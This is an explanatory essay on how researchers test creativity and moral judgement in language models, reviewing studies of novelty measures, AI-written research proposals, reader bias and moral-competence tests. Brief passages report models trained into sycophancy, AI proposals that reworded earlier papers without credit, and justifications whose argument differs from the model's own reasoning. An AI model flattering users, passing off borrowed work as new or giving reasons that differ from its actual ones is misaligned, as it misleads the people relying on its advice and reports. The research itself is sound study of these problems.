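No program can confirm that a poem is good in the way that a proof assistant can confirm that a proof is correct. Psychologists usually define a creative work as one that is new and also makes sense or serves its purpose. By this definition, neither a random string of words nor a copy of a good poem is creative, because the string makes no sense and the copy isn't new.

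The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the mind that produces them from ideas that are new in history. A known theorem that a student works out for herself is new only in the first sense. An idea is new to a language model if neither the training data nor the prompt contained it. A model trained only on text from before Einstein's work on relativity would be creative in this sense if it rediscovered the theory. The first proof of an old conjecture is new in both senses.

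Each part of the definition needs its own test. Researchers can check novelty by comparing a work with the training data or, to find out whether it is new in history, with everything published. Readers are poor judges of novelty because nobody has read all of that text. But informed readers can judge whether a metaphor works, which a search can't show.

### Counting unseen phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that never occur in a given corpus. For example, "The clock swallowed another slow afternoon" contains four three-word sequences. If the corpus contains "another slow afternoon" but not the other three, the sentence scores 75%. Shuffled into "Afternoon clock another the swallowed slow", it would probably score 100%, because people rarely put words in that order.

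Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how well a graded version of this measure tracks creativity. The graded version scores an expression by how rarely its words follow one another in the training text. They took 50 passages of fiction from the New Yorker and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 more from summaries of them. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five each. 26 professional writers gave 8,618 ratings of short expressions, judging whether each one made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

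An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of unseen wording roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. Even so, writers did not find the expression creative in about 91% of their ratings of the highest-scoring quarter. This is partly because creative phrases are rare in any prose, and the writers called only about 7% of all the expressions novel.

The measure also misses creative writing that uses ordinary words. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative scored below average on it. One writer praised a line from a human story, "Even when you're here, you're not here", for showing the narrator's distance from his partner, although its wording is very common. An expression can also score very high without making sense in context, as when GPT-5 had someone say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

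Saakyan and colleagues found that more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context in the two open models' passages, but not in the human passages. A model can therefore raise its novelty score just by writing stranger text. The odds of an expression being judged creative were 50% to 59% as high for each of the four models as for humans. But the New Yorker is a high standard for comparison, and five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude are limited evidence about those models.

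### Old ideas in new words

A model can also reword an old idea so thoroughly that counting phrases won't reveal the source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for it. When the experts found a close match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier paper to confirm it. By this standard, 24% of the documents copied a published method or borrowed heavily from a few papers without credit. The figure rises to 36% if it includes matches where the earlier researchers could not be reached.

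One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched the method of a 2023 paper step by step, but used "resonance graph" where the paper had "weighted adjacency matrix". The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin found none of the confirmed sources.

This is good evidence that some apparently new ideas are old, but it doesn't show that models borrow more than people do, because the experts didn't examine any human proposals with the same suspicion. The borrowed material may also have come from the prompt rather than the model's memory, because the system that wrote most of the proposals first searched for related papers and gave the model ten of their abstracts.

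### The same metaphor from different models

If models mostly draw on their training, those trained on similar text should tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

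Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even if they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Some of the effect remains, because the pairs Jiang and colleagues studied exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

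The content of the answers is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. This fits the training explanation well, because people have made that comparison since antiquity. But neither study has a human baseline, so we don't know whether the models reproduce a human habit accurately or exaggerate it.

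A model can also give answers other than its usual one. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that could be classified. This share fell to about 35% when the prompt asked for the work of a poet who avoids clichés, or told the model to avoid what most models would write. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so these prompts may mainly have made existing alternatives more common.

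Some patterns also recur in models' research ideas. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models summaries of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the published ideas. But the researchers had asked the models for gaps across the earlier work, which may have encouraged such ideas.

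### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Blind comparisons with experts offer better evidence of general ability. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals that 49 language-processing researchers each wrote with proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

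*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the contest favoured the AI system in one respect, because each person contributed a single idea while the system chose from a large pool. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, though only about 200 were distinct. Most researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers may also have mistaken unfamiliar ideas for new ones. Si and colleagues published four of the AI proposals as examples, and Gupta and Pruthi later confirmed that two of them, including "Semantic Resonance", copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work.

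In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI idea. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers rated without knowing where the idea came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
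|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new, so the fall in novelty scores suggests that the first reviewers had partly rated how new the proposals sounded. The human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once.

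The follow-up therefore removes the evidence that the model had better ideas than experts, but it doesn't show that the model had no ability. Reviewers rated projects based on its ideas not far below those based on experts' ideas, and the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old.

Newer models show a similar weakness. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the proposals alongside 96 papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was widest for proposals that resembled no 2026 paper, which counts against their being brilliant ideas that people had overlooked.

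This comparison put the models at a greater disadvantage than the one by Si and colleagues did. The human ideas came from finished papers, whose authors could already have dropped ideas that didn't work. Most of the models were their developers' smaller, cheaper ones. The reviewers also weren't effectively blind, since they identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written.

Tests of models' creativity can easily set a standard that people would also fail. *TasteVal* (2026) sorted AI research experiments by novelty, from tuning standard settings to inventing something new. It found no inventions among 540 submissions from 18 models, but it also found none among the submissions from human experts, 72% of which combined existing techniques.

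Running the experiments is the best test of a research idea's value, and doing so is becoming easier. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically implements hundreds of model-written ideas and uses the results to guide the search for better ones. Nobody can test a poem this way, so its value depends on readers' judgement.

### What the "made by AI" label does

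Readers rate the same work differently depending on who they think made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment with ten poems, five by human poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. One group was told that named poets had written all ten, and another that an AI program had. The poets' names raised the average rating by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this effect may come from the poets' fame rather than from the belief that a human wrote the poems.

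A third group, which was told nothing about the authors, rated the AI poems 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18. Here the poems themselves affected the ratings more than the label did. Many readers may find a modern imitation easier to enjoy than Chaucer or T. S. Eliot, and specialists might rank the poems differently, so the ratings don't show that ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Shakespeare.

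The effect is smaller for pictures. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 pictures with randomly assigned labels. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 0.18 points (d = 0.51). By convention that is a medium effect, but here d is the average difference divided by how much the difference varied from person to person. It shows that the bias was fairly consistent across people, not that it was large.

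Deliberate thought seems to strengthen the bias. *Where does the bias begin?* reports that the AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points (d of about 0.10) when people viewed artworks under a heavy mental load. The effect was about four times as large when they could consider the artworks carefully.

People still guess whether a work is human-made or AI-made when the label is removed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else. This was true of both AI-made and human-made favourites. People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign of a human artist.

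### Testing a single work

Suppose a user and a model write a story about a clockmaker who sells people extra hours. In the final scene, the customers learn that the hours came from the end of their own lives. The user suggested the clockmaker and commented on three drafts, and now thinks the model's twist is brilliant.

The first step is for someone who knows short fiction well to search for earlier stories with the same twist, assuming that one exists. A model can suggest candidates, but a person should read them, because models also make new ideas sound old. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems described research ideas as already studied more often when reviewers had rated them most novel (58%) than when reviewers had rated them least novel (28%). The systems may have memorized the papers that introduced the most novel ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*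 (2026) describes 25 pairs of ideas where a model had picked the wrong idea as the more novel one. A human expert who didn't know where the ideas came from chose correctly every time.

Next, the user can cut the conversation off just before the twist appeared, generate perhaps 100 stories from that point, and do the same with several other models. If most of the stories contain the twist, it is probably a commonplace that the models learned in training, however fresh it seemed to the user. If none of the original model's 100 stories contains it, the model probably produces it less than 3% of the time from that point, and the user was lucky to get it.

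An evaluator should then remove the user's own ideas from the conversation one at a time and rerun it. If the twist appears only when the user has asked where the extra hours come from, the user deserves a large share of the credit, because that question contains much of the idea. If the twist still appears when the prompt mentions only a clockmaker, the user contributed much less.

Finally, experienced readers of fiction should rate the story blind, alongside the model's other drafts and stories that people wrote from the same premise.

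General ability is the best explanation if the search finds no source for the twist, the twist appears in some of the replays without hints but is uncommon in other models, and readers rate the story well above an ordinary draft. The search is the weakest step, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models and an obscure source is easy to miss.

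## Ethical judgement

Good moral advice doesn't have to be new. Telling someone to keep a promise to a dying friend may be right even if thousands of people have written it before, so finding the same advice in a model's training data doesn't make the advice worse. But finding it there leaves open whether the model judged the case or repeated what people usually say about cases like it.

Ethical judgement is harder to trace to its source than reasoning or creativity. Thoughtful people disagree about many ethical questions, so researchers have no agreed answers to check a model's replies against. Developers also train for the behaviour directly by rewarding replies that people find considerate and fair. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how this training moved models' outputs towards human moral preferences but also encouraged sycophancy, or agreeing with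 users even when they are wrong. Readers often share the values a reply expresses, and can easily mistake their own agreement for good judgement by the model.

### Performance and competence

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., 2026), a Nature paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, mainly distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that advises a nurse to report a colleague's medication error performs well, but it shows competence only if the advice depended on something like the risk to patients, and not just on what usually follows the words "nurse" and "error".

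The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling moral competence from an imitation of it by looking at the output. With people, we usually infer competence from performance, because someone who regularly gives good advice probably understands the issues. Freire and colleagues point out that this inference is doubtful for a language model, which may produce the same advice by reproducing patterns in its training data. That data includes the standard dilemmas of moral psychology and a great deal of commentary on them. Moral competence is also not enough for moral agency, which requires acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for the result.

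Haas and colleagues propose testing models on new cases where the familiar answer is wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships, where a model that matches surface patterns might repeat what people write about incest. They also recommend asking the same question in different words and formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short open reply.

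Another test is to change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's judgement should reflect that difference, and should not depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

The last problem they raise is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, and no test, however clever, solves it. Freire and colleagues describe a related difficulty, that one model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. A model that gives different advice in two countries might be taking account of local norms or might have no stable view. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

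### How people rate AI moral advice

Readers' ratings measure performance, and models do well on them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. According to UAB Reporter, many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, the New York Times advice column.

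In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. In a review of several studies of moral judgement, Freire and colleagues report that participants tended to give models' answers more credit than people's. Raters may be rewarding fluent prose even when they don't know who wrote it.

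In the pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants compared the usefulness of GPT-4's and the columnist's advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist. To reduce differences in style, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies as an example to follow. This made the comparison fairer, but it also showed the model how an expert sets out a moral problem, so part of the quality of its advice may have come from the prompt.

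People may also think less of an ethical judgement if they believe a machine wrote it, as they may with poems and pictures. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people read judgements by humans and by early GPT-3.5 models and guessed which were which. This design lets researchers separate the effect of who wrote a judgement from the effect of who readers think wrote it.

### Mature moral language from every model

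If models learned only how good moral reasoning sounds, researchers might expect the same elevated language from every model on every problem. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found something close to this. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Each model answered each dilemma three times under three kinds of prompt, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or the view of a moral philosopher.

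Judge models then sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The human figures below are approximate.

| Kohlberg's stages | Main reasons given | Models' answers | Human adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment or self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations, or rules | 13% | 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles | 86% | 20% |

Kasat and colleagues ran ten analyses and found that larger models scored higher, but average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and size explained about 5% of the variation. The type of training had no significant effect overall (p = 0.065), although among the largest models, those trained for reasoning scored higher than the general-purpose ones. The prompts made no significant difference either. Average stages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem,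 in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several.

The models' stated reasons mostly matched their choices (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers associated with stage 3 or 4. The remaining analyses examined moral vocabulary, the length of the answers and the judges' confidence, features of the text that predicted a high stage, and how the mix of stages varied with model size. Dense, grammatically complex answers tended to score higher, so the scores probably partly reflect style.

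Based on this, Kasat and colleagues hypothesise that post-training teaches a model the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

The finding about language is convincing, but human development is a poor standard for judging what produces that language. Children first reason from punishment and self-interest because they are young. A language model learns from text written mostly by adults, including philosophers and judges, so there is no reason to expect it to pass through the same stages. A calculator can do arithmetic without first learning to count, and a model might likewise reason morally without going through the earlier stages. A model that reasons competently about ethics and one that only imitates such reasoning would both produce a lot of stage 5 and 6 language, so the high scores hardly favour either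 explanation.

Consistency across dilemmas is also ambiguous. Someone who reasons from fairness in a dilemma about stolen food and in one about a crowded lifeboat gets the same stage for both, even though the two arguments differ. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90. This statistic treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, so a high value mainly means that the same models score highest on every dilemma.

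The mismatch between reasons and choices would be better evidence, but Kohlberg's stages classify only reasons. One man might steal the drug because life matters more than property, and another because he fears his in-laws, so assigning a stage to the theft itself requires an extra assumption.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because it included no pure base model. Kasat and colleagues offer a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control, arguing that it received less moral training and scored lower. Its vocabulary was sparser, but in their own results its average stage was 5.33, above the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. They accept that their behavioural evidence can't prove what post-training did.

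### Whether models know what matters

A more direct approach is to check whether a model notices the considerations that an expert would. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Even leading models met only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the task was unfair, because the philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might include while the models had written a single answer. So they asked models to write marking criteria too, and checked how much of the philosophers' content the models' criteria included.

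| Model | Score for the model's own answer | Philosophers' content in the model's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Models can evidently list many more of the considerations that matter in these cases than their answers include. But the small models were nearly as good as the large ones at listing considerations and much worse at answering, so listing may depend mostly on training on a great deal of moral discussion. A useful control would be to take the criteria a model wrote for one dilemma and mark them against the philosophers' points for another. If they still covered half of those points, much of the score would come from remarks that suit any dilemma, such as "consider everyone affected".

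The models also raised 5,748 considerations that the philosophers had missed, more than twice the 2,542 that the philosophers raised and the models had missed. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting concrete steps. On consequences, harms and benefits, the two sides were almost level, with 878 extra points from the models and 917 from the philosophers. The models' advantage was largely in describing what a good answer looks like, which is also what models learn best by imitation.

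Finally, Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it judged too specific. The average score for the models' original answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. All 13 models, including one with only 4 billion weights, gained 17 to 21 points. Some of the original criteria seem unfairly strict, but more lenient marking would raise every score in the same way.

Zhu and Lazar's results count against the claim that models miss most of what matters morally. But as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, the results don't show that a model reaches its verdict because of the considerations it lists.

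### Moral concepts before and after post-training

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, which helps show what each stage of training contributes. They used a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in the activations that should correspond to the concern.

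They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions separated the labelled posts from a comparison group in all seven base models. The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even in the layer where it was greatest. If both groups of posts follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen labelled post would lie further along the direction than a randomly chosen comparison post 55% to 69% of the time.

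Moral concepts therefore form during pretraining, before developers reward the model for good behaviour. Post-training changed these concepts in ways that depended on the developer. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five concepts in Qwen2.5-7B. The directions pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4% after post-training.

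Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Llama's answers moved more than three times as much after post-training as before, while the Qwen models' answers moved less.

The models therefore use these concepts rather than only mimicking moral vocabulary. But the questionnaire consists of direct questions about moral concerns, and a model that agrees more strongly that loyalty matters may still judge a case of divided loyalties badly. A model needs a clear concept of cruelty to continue a novel with a convincing villain, just as the novelist needs one to write it. To find out whether post-training also produces the elevated language that Kasat and colleagues found, researchers could give these seven pairs the same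 dilemmas.

### Challenging the argument

A person who has memorised an argument often gets stuck when someone questions one of its steps. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether the same happens to models. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer and proceeded in four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict, and the researchers keep both the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it presents to the user.
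2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences, and adapts the standard critical questions for that type to the case.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models mark whether its claims are reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People settle disagreements about whether a defence failed.

For example, a model might argue that a doctor should hide a diagnosis because the truth would distress the patient. The critical questions would be how likely the distress is and whether hiding the diagnosis has other consequences, such as depriving the patient of time to plan. A copied argument may contain no answer to either.

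Only 18.2% of the defences failed on any criterion. Seven of the nine models failed less than 13% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 50.6%. Most failures came from hedging, and only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Some of the hedging may have been good judgement, since a reasonable person qualifies a claim after hearing a fair objection. The marking scheme can't distinguish such qualifications from evasion.

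Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results on these dilemmas disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, in which an imitation fails under questioning. That seems right, but the results don't rule out a weaker form, in which an imitation can often withstand questioning. A model trained on millions of arguments has also been trained on the objections and the replies. If a competent model has a 95% chance of defending its verdict well and a fluent imitator has an 80% chance, a successful defence multiplies the odds that the model is competent by only about 1.2.

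Asking each model to defend the opposite verdict would make the test more informative. If a model defended both verdicts equally well, the quality of its first defence would be little evidence of why it chose that verdict. There is already some evidence that models' justifications differ from their reasons. For each model whose reasoning the judge could read, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications (16%) as in the reasoning (8%).

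### One dilemma, reworded and changed

The most revealing tests examine what changes a model's decision. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) had the same nine models play a support agent for a smart-home company. The company wants the agent to flag customers whose plan doesn't suit their needs. A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and the agent must decide whether to recommend it anyway.

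The researchers wrote five versions with the same facts in different words. They also varied the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The wording shouldn't affect the decision, but the price may. These invented figures show how often three imaginary models might recommend the upgrade:

| Model's behaviour | Small fee, wording A | Small fee, wording B | Half the pension, wording A | Half the pension, wording B |
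|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the facts | 95% | 93% | 4% | 5% |
| Follows the wording | 95% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| Always recommends | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The third model would pass any test that changed only the wording, so a test of moral competence has to change the facts as well.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved most like the first model when the researchers averaged over the five wordings. It recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly responded to the price. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade least often at the fourth price, then more often at the fifth, which is hard to defend on any moral view. Libert and colleagues measure such reversals by dividing the net change by the total movement,

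M = |p₅ − p₁| / (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|),

where p₁ to p₅ are the rates at the five prices, and they adjust the result for chance variation. Rates of 80%, 60%, 40%, 10% and 30% would give 50/90, or 0.56, while a steady fall would give 1.

Averages can hide the effect of wording. Across this and two similar scenarios, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. These are worst cases, and the scenarios forced a choice between two defensible actions, so a small change in wording may be enough to change the decision. Even so, a decision that depends on phrasing does not rest on the morally relevant facts.

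A model can also keep following a principle when the reason for it no longer applies. In another scenario, an agent for a financial company had to decide whether to explain the company's data policy to a customer or just link to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the details, which shows a reasonable preference for openness. But it still gave them after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

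The moral features that models identify in a scenario appear to be more stable than the judgements they give. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled to pick out what was morally relevant when a scenario contained irrelevant detail. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, had more encouraging results. Eight newer models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chats added to the prompt. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the meaning of the lists stayed similar, with average similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

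That gap shows that the lists were not just generic, since generic lists would have matched across unrelated scenarios too. Some of the similarity may still come from shared subject matter, such as both lists mentioning a hospital. The study also didn't change any morally relevant facts, so it can't show whether the lists would have changed when they should.

Both experiments tested GPT-5.4. Its lists of what mattered stayed stable when irrelevant details were added, but its choices could shift by 97 points when only the wording changed. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a model can identify the right considerations without basing its decision on them. Researchers could test this by asking for the list and the decision together, then changing the fact that the model listed as most important. If the customer's budget was the reason for not recommending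 the upgrade, making her wealthy should change the decision, while changing only her name should not.
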